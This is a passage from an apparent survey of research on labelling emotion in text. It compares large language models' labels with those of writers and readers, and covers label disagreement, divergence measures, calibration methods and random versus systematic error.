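| Perceived emotion | What would a typical reader think she feels? | excitement |
| Evoked emotion | What does one particular reader feel? | envy in an old colleague, worry in her sister |

A model that answers "excitement" is right about the expressed and perceived emotions and wrong about the felt one. The evoked emotion differs from reader to reader, so no single label can be right about it.

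The expressed and perceived emotions match here only because readers understand the post as she intended. If she had meant "can't wait" as a bitter joke and most readers had missed it, the post would express bitterness but readers would still perceive excitement. The two can also differ when a model is asked to write a text expressing a particular emotion. Expressed emotion is hard to measure because researchers have to ask the writer what she meant, and readers can report only what they perceive. GoEmotions, for example, was meant to record expressed emotion, but its labels record perceived emotion.

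Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, draw almost the same four-way distinction and note that studies rarely cover more than two of the four together. Some projects now state their target. SemEval-2025 Task 11, a multilingual competition in emotion detection, asked for the emotions that most readers would think a speaker is experiencing. This excludes both the speaker's true emotions and the reader's own, as Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin (2025) explain in *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11*. *iNews* (2025) instead compares a model's prediction of how strongly a news post will arouse one particular person with that person's own rating.

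According to *GoodNewsEveryone*, Buechel and Hahn found that annotators agreed more when they rated the reader's emotion than when they rated the writer's. Higher agreement is a poor reason to choose a target, though. A company that wants to know how an announcement will come across needs perceived emotion, while a researcher who uses posts to track loneliness needs felt emotion. Even a perfect model of perceived emotion would count the woman in the new flat as happy.

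### Do gold labels understate models?

Niu and colleagues argue that tests against gold labels make language models look worse than they are. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests count a model's label as an error when it differs from the gold label.
2. When GPT-4's label differs from the gold label, people who don't know which is which usually prefer GPT-4's.
3. The label that such people prefer is more likely to be correct.
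4. Therefore many of GPT-4's supposed errors are correct labels, and its test scores are too low.

The first premise describes how the tests work, except that some give partial credit. Niu and colleagues tested the second in an experiment. They drew 500 texts each from ISEAR, SemEval-2018 and GoEmotions, then removed 43 that GPT-4 had refused to label and all those on which GPT-4 and the dataset gave exactly the same answer, which left 990. They recruited 59 native speakers of American English, who saw each text with both answers in random order. These evaluators rated from 1 to 7 how accurately each answer reflected "the text writer's emotion", then picked the one they agreed with more.

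GPT-4's labels received 62% of the votes overall, with 61% on ISEAR, 58% on SemEval and 66% on GoEmotions. Of the 59 evaluators, 53 chose GPT-4's labels more often than the human ones, three chose the human labels more often and three were evenly split. A few evaluators could not have produced this pattern alone, so the second premise seems to hold for GPT-4 and this group of evaluators.

The 62% is GPT-4's share of the votes on texts where its answer differed from the human label, so it isn't an accuracy score. The two answers were identical on about 32% of the texts that GPT-4 labelled. If those count as ties, GPT-4's share falls to about 42% and the human labels' share is 26%. Many of the differences were also partial. In SemEval and GoEmotions, one extra emotion was enough to make two answers differ, and they differed on about nine texts in ten. In ISEAR, which allows only one label,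 they differed on about a quarter.

The third premise is much weaker. People can prefer one label without thinking the other wrong, and these evaluators often did. They rated the human label 3 or lower in only 24% of cases, compared with 15% for GPT-4's label. So in at least three-fifths of the votes for GPT-4, the voter had rated the human label 4 or higher.

ISEAR presents a harder problem because its labels come from the writers themselves. The evaluators were asked which label better reflected the writer's emotion, and most of their votes went to the label that contradicted the writer's own. These votes are partly defensible. GPT-4 labelled 260 of ISEAR's anger texts as sadness, and someone who remembers a betrayal may well have felt both. But if the target is what the writer felt, and the writer said anger, then sadness is at best a secondary emotion. The evaluators were judging the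 emotion they perceived in the text, even though they were asked about the writer's.

The evaluators also often disagreed. All three picked the same side on only 40.5% of the texts with three confident judgements. Three people voting at random, each with a 62% chance of choosing GPT-4, would have been unanimous on 29%. The overall lean towards GPT-4 is real, since it comes from 2,948 votes, but the votes don't reliably show which gold labels are wrong. Niu and colleagues advise against using GPT-4 without human oversight, and instead test it as a filter for human labels.

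GPT-4's lead on GoEmotions may come partly from where the human judges lived. The original raters lived in India and the evaluators in the United States, so GPT-4's labels might be closer to how Americans read Reddit. Niu and colleagues' explanation, which could also be true, is that a list of 28 options tires people and leads to mistakes.

So the argument holds for perceived emotion, at least with American readers, who found GPT-4's labels somewhat more fitting than the datasets' labels. A test that counts every difference between the two as an error can't detect this. The finding doesn't show that GPT-4 can identify what a writer felt more accurately than the writer can.

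### Asking the writers

Several studies have gone to the writers directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the 28 GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models also labelled the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels, averaging over the emotions:

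| Annotators | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three people unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

None of these scores is good. On at least half of the posts, the majority label from people unlike the author matched none of the author's own labels. A serious mismatch remained when Li and colleagues merged the categories into seven broad groups, so confusion between similar emotions such as joy and excitement does not fully explain it.

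The models lead because of higher recall. They found half of the emotions that authors had ticked and were no more precise than the human annotators. Some of the lead probably comes from the voting. The human vote kept an emotion only if two people out of three had ticked it, so people who disagree a lot will lose many labels, including correct ones. The models' labels agreed more often, so more of them were kept. A comparison of single annotators might well show a smaller gap.

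Individually, annotators who shared the author's demographic traits did slightly better than the others, with an average F1 of 0.30 against 0.28. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race helped even less. The improvement was statistically significant, but the median F1 per post was 0.40 both with and without the information. This isn't surprising, since annotators usually lacked more personal information. They did well when a post contained "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the emotion depended on an earlier message or on something in the author's life. A few authors also seem to have ticked boxes carelessly. Li and colleagues kept those labels because nobody else could say what the author had meant, and most of them were among the worst-matched posts.

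Li and colleagues write about writers' "private states", but they asked what the post expressed, so the woman in the new flat could honestly have ticked "excitement". Their results are evidence about expressed emotion, as reported by the writers themselves. Readers' labels could differ even more from what the writers felt.

Bagdon and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 1,101 authors supplied 7,200 posts that combined text with an image. Three readers each labelled 1,440 of the posts. Individual readers matched the author's label with a macro F1 of 0.47 and one another's labels with 0.57. The difference was greatest for joy, where readers matched one another at 0.82 and the authors at 0.58. Readers can be nearly unanimous that a post is joyful when its author meant something else, perhaps surprise, the emotion they recognised worst.

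A majority vote of the three readers scored 0.48, hardly better than one reader alone. Voting would have cancelled out many of the readers' errors if those errors had been independent, so either the readers misread the posts in the same way or the posts don't contain enough information. Adding readers makes a gold label a better measure of perceived emotion, but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what the writer meant.

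Bagdon and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts images. It scored 0.47 with the text alone and 0.49 with the text and image, about the same as a human reader. The models' clear lead in the study by Li and colleagues may therefore depend on larger models, voting, or both.

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (*Fluent but Unfeeling*, 2026) used labels that writers had given without being asked. They collected about 33,700 Reddit passages in which people name their own emotion, in phrases like "I feel" followed by an emotion word. They hid the emotion word and had the model guess it from the rest of the passage. In one passage, the writer is afraid after getting a part in a film because the director doesn't know that the writer can't act.

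GPT-4o chose the writer's exact emotion word 31% of the time, and 36% when given four similar passages as examples. This test is harsh because the data contain 251 emotion words, and "grateful" counts as wrong if the writer said "thankful". Shu and colleagues also tried a looser test that accepts any word associated with the same basic emotions and polarity, but GPT-4o's scores rose only to 39% and 44%. The larger models tended to overuse a few words, such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", where people wrote "irritated", "restless" or "demoralized".

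RoBERTa, a much smaller model, got 32% of the exact words right with no examples, slightly more than GPT-4o. It was trained to fill in missing words, which gives it an advantage here. Its score suggests that the test measures knowledge of how people phrase things as well as what they feel.

Shu and colleagues then gave three experts on emotion 213 passages where GPT-4o's best guess clearly differed from the writer's word, without telling them whose word was whose. A majority of the experts chose GPT-4o's word for 97 passages, the writer's for 89, and said both fitted equally well for 5. On the other 22, all three gave different answers. GPT-4o's small lead could easily be chance, and the experts were unanimous on only 36% of the passages. They often chose the writer's word because it suited the surrounding details, and GPT-4o's because it was more specific or closer to a textbook definition.

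As with ISEAR, the writer's own word is the right answer by definition, yet experts rejected it about half the time. Judging whether a label is plausible to a reader, even an expert one, tests perceived emotion, while the writers' words show what people said they felt. If the woman in the new flat had written "I'm so excited", the correct answer would have been "excited", whatever she actually felt. The labels are evidence of felt emotion only as far as the writers were candid. People may be candid more often on Reddit, where they mostly use pseudonyms, than on a page their family reads.

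Researchers have studied felt emotion less. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) describes earlier work by Kajiwara and colleagues, who found that readers tended to underestimate writers' emotions, especially anger and trust. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, participants reported their own emotions and three outsiders labelled the same messages. The outsiders' labels agreed only weakly with the participants' reports, with an average alpha of 0.21. A business that labels its support chats will probably miss much of what its customers feel, whether it uses people or models.

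The most encouraging result for felt emotion comes from the SemEval-2026 Task 2 competition. American service workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal at the same time. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 some labelled examples, often from the same writer, and asked it to label the rest. Its scores correlated with the writers' own at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, while a simple BERT-based program reached 0.56 and 0.30. There was no human reader for comparison. The texts are a best case because the writers were trying to say how they felt, so the results are weak evidence about people who pretend to feel better than they do.

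### Are models closer to readers than to writers?

A model that learns about emotion from what people write about each other might label a text as a reader would rather than as its writer would. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) gave a hint of this before large language models took over the task. It tested a classifier trained to predict writers' labels. The classifier predicted those labels slightly better than human readers did, with an F1 of 0.18 against 0.15. It matched readers' labels better, with an F1 of 0.25, even though it had never been trained on them. However, five readers seem to have supplied more labels per text than one writer, which would make the readers' labels easier to match.

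Tak and Gratch (2024) tested the idea on GPT-4 in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*. They began with 200 short stories that psychologists had written to suggest particular emotions in a character. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.96 for valence and 0.89 for anger, but only 0.67 for surprise. The stories are not about real people whose feelings could differ from what readers perceive, so this part of the study can only support claims about perceived emotion.

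Their other experiment used mostly short descriptions of real events that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger had collected from crowd workers. For 1,200 descriptions, the writer had named the emotion they felt and given 21 appraisal ratings, and five readers had tried to guess those answers. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, such as how pleasant or sudden it was, who caused it and whether they could control it. Many psychologists think that appraisals largely determine which emotion follows. Someone who loses a job and blames the manager is likely to be angry, while someone who blames themselves is more likely to feel guilt or shame.

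GPT-4's ratings agreed more with the average of the five readers than with the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. These are the alphas for a few of them, together with the mean over all 21:

| Appraisal | GPT-4 and author | GPT-4 and average reader | Among single readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Own responsibility | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Effort needed | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
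| Urgency | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Accepting the consequences | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mean of all 21 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has learned the viewpoint of an average observer. But their method favours that conclusion because it compares GPT-4 with the average of five readers and with a single author, and an average is easier to match, as it was for GPT-5 on the financial tweets. A rough correction, based on how well the readers agreed with one another, puts GPT-4's agreement with a single reader at a little under 0.50, barely above its 0.46 with the author. GPT-4 may still agree more with readers than with the author, but averaging could explain most of the gap in the table. The same caution applies to their finding that GPT-4's emotion labels are closer to the readers' majority choice than to the author's.

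Either way, the result is good for anyone who needs perceived emotion, since GPT-4 tracks the consensus of a small panel quite well. For felt emotion, a model should be judged by whether it gets closer to the author than a human reader would. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) tested this on the same 1,200 descriptions in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, taking the author's own ratings as correct. On the scale from 1 to 5, the root mean square error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 1.45 for GPT-4 and 1.57 for a single reader. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on all 21 appraisals. A RoBERTa model trained for the task had earlier reached 1.40.

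An error of about one and a half points on a five-point scale is large. When Bagdon and colleagues collected appraisals for social media posts, human readers did about as well as a program that gave every post the average rating. Doing slightly better than a single reader is therefore an easy standard to meet.

Ruder and colleagues also report that people, who had been less accurate than GPT-4, became more accurate when each label was decided by a majority vote of five. Voting cut the error to 1.12 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for people. It makes sense that people would gain more, because five people make different mistakes while five runs of one model mostly repeat the same ones. But GPT-4's improvement is hard to believe. In a separate check, its runs differed from one another by only about 0.6, and averaging away variation of that size would lower an error of 1.45 to about 1.4. Unless the runs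 used for voting were much less consistent, something else must have reduced the error.

GPT-4 also had to choose the author's emotion from 13 options after words naming that emotion were removed from the text. It chose correctly about 55% of the time.

People and models are both limited by what a description leaves out. Readers can tell from a few words that a funeral was unpleasant, but not whether the writer felt able to live with the consequences. On that appraisal, neither GPT-4 nor the readers agreed with the writer much beyond chance. Both did better with longer descriptions, with errors levelling off at around 400 to 500 characters, but about two-thirds of the descriptions had fewer than 100. GoEmotions comments are also short, averaging 13 words.

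## Whether model labels reflect human disagreement

A short comment often supports more than one reading, but the usual gold label records only one. Suppose three people read each of 100 posts, and on every post two see annoyance and one sees amusement. A majority vote labels all 100 posts "annoyance", although a third of the readings were amusement. Another 100 posts on which everyone saw annoyance would get the same labels, so someone who has only the majority labels can't tell the plainly irritated posts from the ones that might be jokes.

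In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for genuine variation in labels, which arises when a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. She argues that the usual practice of minimising this variation assumes a single true label that may not exist. A model can match the majority label on every item and still miss this variation.

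### Why readers disagree

Three readers could label the earlier post about the street light that the council took three years to fix as relief, annoyance and grief. The grief label is probably a slip. Relief and annoyance both fit the words, and the writer's other posts might show which is right. But a reader who has spent years complaining to the same council may read every such post as sarcastic, and more context might not change that.

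Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these three sources into one formula:

observed label = true label + difficulty of the text + habits of the annotator + slip of the moment

For subjective tasks, some researchers let the true label differ from one annotator to the next. To tell an annotator's consistent tendency from a one-time mistake, a researcher needs the same person to label the same text again, which few emotion projects arrange. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which covers the different task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, instead has annotators explain each label. This helps to separate mistakes from defensible readings. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes between vague instructions and texts that contain too little information. Better instructions can fix the first problem, but they can't supply missing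 context, such as the rest of a conversation.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines patterns of disagreement in the labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one annotator chose fear, another chose anticipation about 1.5 times as often as usual. Yet each of the two gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated the two emotions as competing readings of a passage, not as a mixture. The third annotator labelled only 184 passages. Her agreement with one colleague is an F1 of 0.08 if blanks count as "no emotion", but 0.39 on the passages she labelled.

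Researchers can keep the share of votes for each emotion instead of the majority label, but this loses information too. Öhman and colleagues give an example in which three quite different sets of answers lead to the same shares, two-thirds for fear and one-third for anticipation:

| What happened | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feelings | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion |
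| Rival readings | fear | fear | anticipation |
| Missing answer, counted as "no" | fear and anticipation | fear | blank |

Some raters also choose more labels than others. In GoEmotions, one rater chose almost two more labels per comment than the others who read the same comments, though most raters were close to the average.

### Entropy and divergence

Vote shares do allow a numerical comparison between people and models. Shannon entropy measures how spread out a set of labels is:

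H(p) = − Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of label k, and the sum runs over all labels with a share above zero. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same label, 1 bit for an even split between two labels and 1.58 bits for an even split between three.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are. If p holds the readers' shares, q the model's, and m the average of the two, then

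JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(k) log₂ [p(k) / m(k)] + ½ Σ q(k) log₂ [q(k) / m(k)]

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sides have no label in common. Suppose readers split equally between amusement, annoyance and neutral, while a model answers "annoyance" every time:

| | Amusement | Annoyance | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (p) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model (q) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (m) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

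In the readers' half of the formula, amusement and neutral each have twice their average share, so each adds 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 1/3. Annoyance has half its average share and subtracts 1/3, for a total of 0.33. The model's half is log₂ (1 ÷ 2/3) = 0.58. The divergence is the mean of the two halves, about 0.46. The entropies are 1.58 bits for the readers and 0 for the model.

The divergence of 0.46 arises because the model gave one answer where readers gave three. No single label would have produced a lower divergence, so the figure doesn't show that the model chose badly. Entropy alone could hide a real mismatch. A model that split its answers evenly between joy, love and pride would match the readers' 1.58 bits exactly, but its divergence from them would be 1.

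### Four models against panels of raters

In April 2026, Inoshita and colleagues used both measures to compare four prompted models with the individual human votes in GoEmotions. They asked each model to label 2,000 comments 40 times each, ten times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. With another 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, they collected 640,000 answers. They also tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions, which gives a probability for every label in a single run.

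The table shows the average divergence from the human votes, first for all comments and then grouped by how much the raters agreed. The last column shows the correlation between human and model entropy, which would be high if a model's answers varied most on the comments raters disagreed on most.

| Annotator | All comments | Raters all agreed | Partly agreed | Shared no label | Entropy correlation |
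|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.47 |

The prompted models' uncertainty correlates only weakly with people's, with correlations near 0.2. A researcher who sent human readers the comments with the most varied model answers would therefore miss many of the comments that people disagree about. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on the dataset to learn how people's labels vary.

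The results for comments on which all raters agreed complicate that conclusion. The prompted models still diverged by 0.31 to 0.56, even though there was no disagreement to reproduce. Some of this may come from how many labels they chose. The prompt asked for every emotion that applied, and if all raters choose annoyance while a model always answers "annoyance, disapproval", the divergence is already 0.31. Inoshita and colleagues list how much more or less often each model used each label than people did. Added up, these differences suggest that GPT-5.4-mini gave about 0.6 more labels per comment than people, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 0.8 more and Llama about 1.0 more. For Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest divergence, the figure is only 0.1.

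Long lists of labels also raise a model's entropy, even if the model gives the same list every time. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was 0.22 at a temperature of 0, where a model's answers should be nearly identical from one run to the next, and 0.21 at a temperature of 1, so its entropy seems to reflect mostly how many emotions it listed. The human figures have the same weakness, since three raters who all tick both love and sadness have an entropy of 1 bit even though they agree completely.

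The trained RoBERTa's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. It learned from the GoEmotions raters' labels, so it had already picked up their labeling habits. It may also have trained on many of the test comments, because the test sample seems to come from the whole corpus. The sample includes comments on which no two raters shared a label, and the standard test set leaves those out.

GoEmotions has only three to five raters per comment, which limits how closely anyone's predictions can match its labels on average. Suppose the whole population of readers is split equally between three labels. A panel of three will choose three different labels only 22% of the time. In 67% of cases two of them will agree, and in 11% all three will. A model that predicted the true split exactly would still have an average divergence of about 0.19 from such panels. The study doesn't report how far one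 panel of people diverges from another, which would have been a helpful comparison.

Annotators agreed fully on a quarter of the sampled comments and not at all on another quarter, and both shares are far higher than in the corpus as a whole. Reweighting the scores to match the corpus changes each prompted model's average divergence by only about 0.01. But the entropy correlations might be lower in a representative sample, because extreme cases are easier to tell apart.

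Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that all four prompted models are small and that repeated runs are a weak substitute for different readers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced Qwen3-8B's divergence from 0.55 to 0.45, but randomness in choosing words doesn't give a model another person's experience. The study is good evidence that these models, used in this way, don't reproduce the votes in GoEmotions, but much weaker evidence about what a larger model could do if asked directly how readers would differ.

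On EmoBank, the models' scores correlated fairly well with people's average ratings for valence (0.49 to 0.67) and poorly for arousal and dominance (0.19 to 0.34). Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error but the lowest correlations because its scores stayed near the middle of the scale, which avoided large errors but did little to distinguish more pleasant or exciting texts from less pleasant or exciting ones.

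### Why gratitude is easier than realization

The models matched people much better on some emotions than on others. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the share of raters who chose it with the share of model answers that included it. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, the GoEmotions label for becoming aware of something. A grateful comment usually contains "thanks", but in a comment such as "Oh, so that's why the door was open" (an invented example), no comparable word signals realization and the reader has to infer it.

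To test this explanation, they gave each emotion a lexical transparency score, the average of two measures that were each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first is the similarity between the embedding of the emotion's name (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and the average embedding of the texts with that label. The second is the share of those texts that contain at least one word listed for the emotion in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary built from crowd workers' judgements.

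Across the 28 labels, the score correlated at 0.51 with agreement between people and models. The correlation was 0.42 for the embedding measure alone and 0.28 for the dictionary measure, though the 0.28 could be due to chance. Agreement averaged 0.47 for the five most transparent labels (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent, which included realization, approval and neutral.

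A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the score may partly measure something else. Demszky and colleagues also found, when they built GoEmotions, that people agree most on emotions that have their own vocabulary. When three raters can't agree on what counts as realization, their votes are noisy, and no annotator can match them closely. Low agreement on realization may therefore be due as much to the label as to the models.

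Inoshita and colleagues advise against using a model without human checks for any emotion where this correlation is below 0.3. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini would need human checks on 16 of the 28 labels, including annoyance and neutral. The threshold is arbitrary, but the length of the list is a reason for caution about using all of GoEmotions' categories.

### Correcting the shares afterwards

A researcher who has human votes for some texts can use them to adjust a model's shares on the rest. Inoshita and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

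- Temperature scaling uses a single number to make all of a model's shares more even or more extreme. Despite the name, it happens after the model has answered.
- Bias correction subtracts each label's average excess. If a model chooses disapproval 18 percentage points too often, the correction takes 18 points off its share and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.
- Isotonic regression learns a separate curve for each emotion, which converts the model's share into the share of people who typically choose that emotion. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.

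They fitted each method on four-fifths of the comments and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every comment had been in a test. These are the resulting divergences:

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
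| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B. Bias correction works best for models with strong biases, such as overusing negative labels, and Qwen3-8B had fewer of these. None of the corrected models came close to RoBERTa's divergence of 0.30.

These gains are modest for the effort. Each fit used 1,600 comments with several human votes apiece, and someone with that much data could consider training a classifier instead. The corrections also treat comments alike if their model shares are the same, so they can't separate a sincere "great job" from a sarcastic one if the model gives the same answers to both.

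### Repeated runs and different models

Models can match people's average ratings closely and still vary much less than people do. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) repeated older psychology experiments in which large groups had rated single words and pictures, but replaced each group with 20 runs of one model at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o's average ratings of words correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal.

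For all five models and on every scale, ratings varied less across the 20 runs than across people, even though the models were instructed to use the full range. Twenty runs therefore give a good estimate of the average person's rating but underestimate how much people differ. Single words are also easier to rate than most text, because they involve no sarcasm or missing conversational context.

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared ratings of how tweeters come across and found only a weak match between the items on which model runs differed most and the items that divided people. If the match were strong, the runs' narrower spread wouldn't matter much. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models' concepts of emotions vary less than people's, even when the people are all from the United States. It also notes that an annotator that hardly varies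 gives labels that others can reproduce, which is an advantage.

Disagreement between models may be more informative than disagreement between runs of the same model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts for each, following the same written instructions they gave to 13 models. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers measured how divided the models were on a text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This value is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

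The 13 models disagreed more on texts that people disagreed about. In the seven studies where the three people agreed more, this measure of disagreement among the models averaged 0.08 on texts where the people were unanimous and 0.25 on texts that split them. The other seven studies gave almost the same figures. An 11-to-2 vote among the models would give about 0.25, whereas a two-to-one vote among three people gives 0.44. Disagreement between models can therefore help to locate contested texts, but it understates how contested they are.

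Nakamura, Tan and Yean were the three human annotators, and most of their questions, such as whether a text is about taxes, have little to do with feelings. The closest to emotion annotation was whether a text used emotive rhetoric, and on that question they agreed no more often than chance would predict (alpha = −0.02). On another task, clearer instructions raised their alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the apparent disagreement between readers can therefore come from unclear instructions, and a model that reproduced the original disagreement on that task would have been reproducing the effect of those instructions.

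### Asking a model to predict the split

A researcher can estimate human disagreement by running a model many times or by asking it what share of people would choose a label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and whether a comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion (three questions based on GoEmotions). Asking for the share correlated better with human disagreement than sampling ten answers in 95% of the matched comparisons, though sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. Inoshita and colleagues relied on sampling, so their results probably understate how well their models could have captured disagreement.

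Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to think step by step, with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Developers train reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

With step-by-step reasoning, the chat models came closer to the split among human annotators in about 70% of comparisons. On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models were closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Results on a random sample of texts were mixed. Ni and colleagues read some of the answers and found that those from the reasoning models mostly focused on applying the guidelines correctly, as if every annotator would do the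 same, while those from the chat models discussed how people's backgrounds might differ. Training on problems with one right answer is a plausible cause, but the study didn't test it directly.

For GoEmotions, the test on divisive texts kept only comments with more than three raters (in practice, five) who split three to two. A program that always answered "50%" would therefore be off by 0.1. The language models' average errors on these comments were 0.19 to 0.29, and even small classifiers trained on thousands of human vote shares were off by 0.14 to 0.19. The test mostly rewards answers close to 50%, so the reasoning models' poor results may mean only that their answers were further from 50%.

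The random samples are a fairer test, because a model has to tell divisive comments from clear ones. On these samples, the best prompted set-ups correlated with human disagreement at 0.27 for positive emotion, 0.44 for negative and 0.18 for ambiguous. DeBERTa, trained on human votes, reached 0.34, 0.53 and 0.29. Both approaches predict disagreement to some extent, but not well enough to replace a panel of readers.

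Large models can learn from vote shares too. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, had two models with 8 billion parameters label GoEmotions comments as positive or negative and state their confidence. They measured how far that confidence was from the share of raters who agreed. Without extra training, Qwen3 was off by 0.235, compared with about 0.25 for always answering "50%". Training on majority labels, which don't show which texts are contested, raised its accuracy from 77% to 83% but left the error at 0.246. When the training data also included vote shares and explanations of why people might disagree, the error fell to 0.156, and a further round of training brought it to 0.147. Llama 3.1 improved in much the same way.

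Christ and Amiriparian (2026), in *Training-Free Text Emotion Tagging via LLM-Based Best-Worst Scaling*, get graded scores without training a model or prompting it for numbers. In best-worst scaling, a survey method, people pick the best and worst of a few options, which is easier than scoring a long list. The model is given a comment and a few of the 28 GoEmotions labels, always including neutral, and picks the most and least likely. After 24 questions per comment, a program links each label to the labels the model ranked as more likely.

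The program then simulates 100 annotators. Each starts at a random label and either chooses it or moves to a label that beat it. Annotators are more likely to choose labels that won most of their comparisons, and they can choose more than one label this way. If 44 of the 100 choose joy, its score is 0.44.

The scores from OLMo 2 32B, the largest model tested, were well calibrated. When scores are well calibrated, about 30% of the comments that score about 0.3 for anger have anger as a gold label. The average error was 0.06, compared with 0.09 when the model scored all 28 emotions at once and 0.21 when it scored them one by one. The F1 score was also highest, at 0.36. A classifier trained on the method's labels reached a macro F1 of 0.33 on the GoEmotions test set, against 0.44 for the same classifier trained on human labels.

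Christ and Amiriparian compared their scores with yes-or-no gold labels, not with the votes on each comment, so good calibration of this kind isn't evidence that the simulated annotators disagree where real ones do. Most emotions are rare, so a method can be well calibrated by giving nearly everything a low score. When they limited each simulated annotator to one label, the calibration error fell further, to 0.03, but F1 dropped to 0.14. They don't claim that the simulation resembles how people decide, and they recommend using model labels only alongside human ones or where human labels are hard to get.

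## Repeatable labels and systematic error

Many projects that label emotion have little use for the individual labels. A health agency, for example, might want to know what share of this month's posts are angry and whether that share has risen since last month. Mistakes on individual posts do no harm here if they cancel out, and whether they do depends on what kind of mistakes the annotator makes.

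### Random and systematic error

Random errors mostly cancel out when many labels are averaged. Someone who rates valence from 1 to 5 will sometimes click a point too high and sometimes a point too low, which hardly changes the average over 10,000 posts. Systematic errors push labels in the same direction, so they remain in the average however many posts are labelled. For example, a model that mistakes blunt phrasing for anger will do so on most blunt posts.

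Random errors in category labels don't always cancel out when the labels are used to estimate a category's share. They cancel only if the annotator misses about as many angry posts as they wrongly label angry. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are angry, and that an annotator marking each post as angry or not makes a random error on one in ten. Because there are many more posts that aren't angry, the errors remove 5 angry posts from the count but add 95 others, so the annotator reports 140 angry posts instead of 50.

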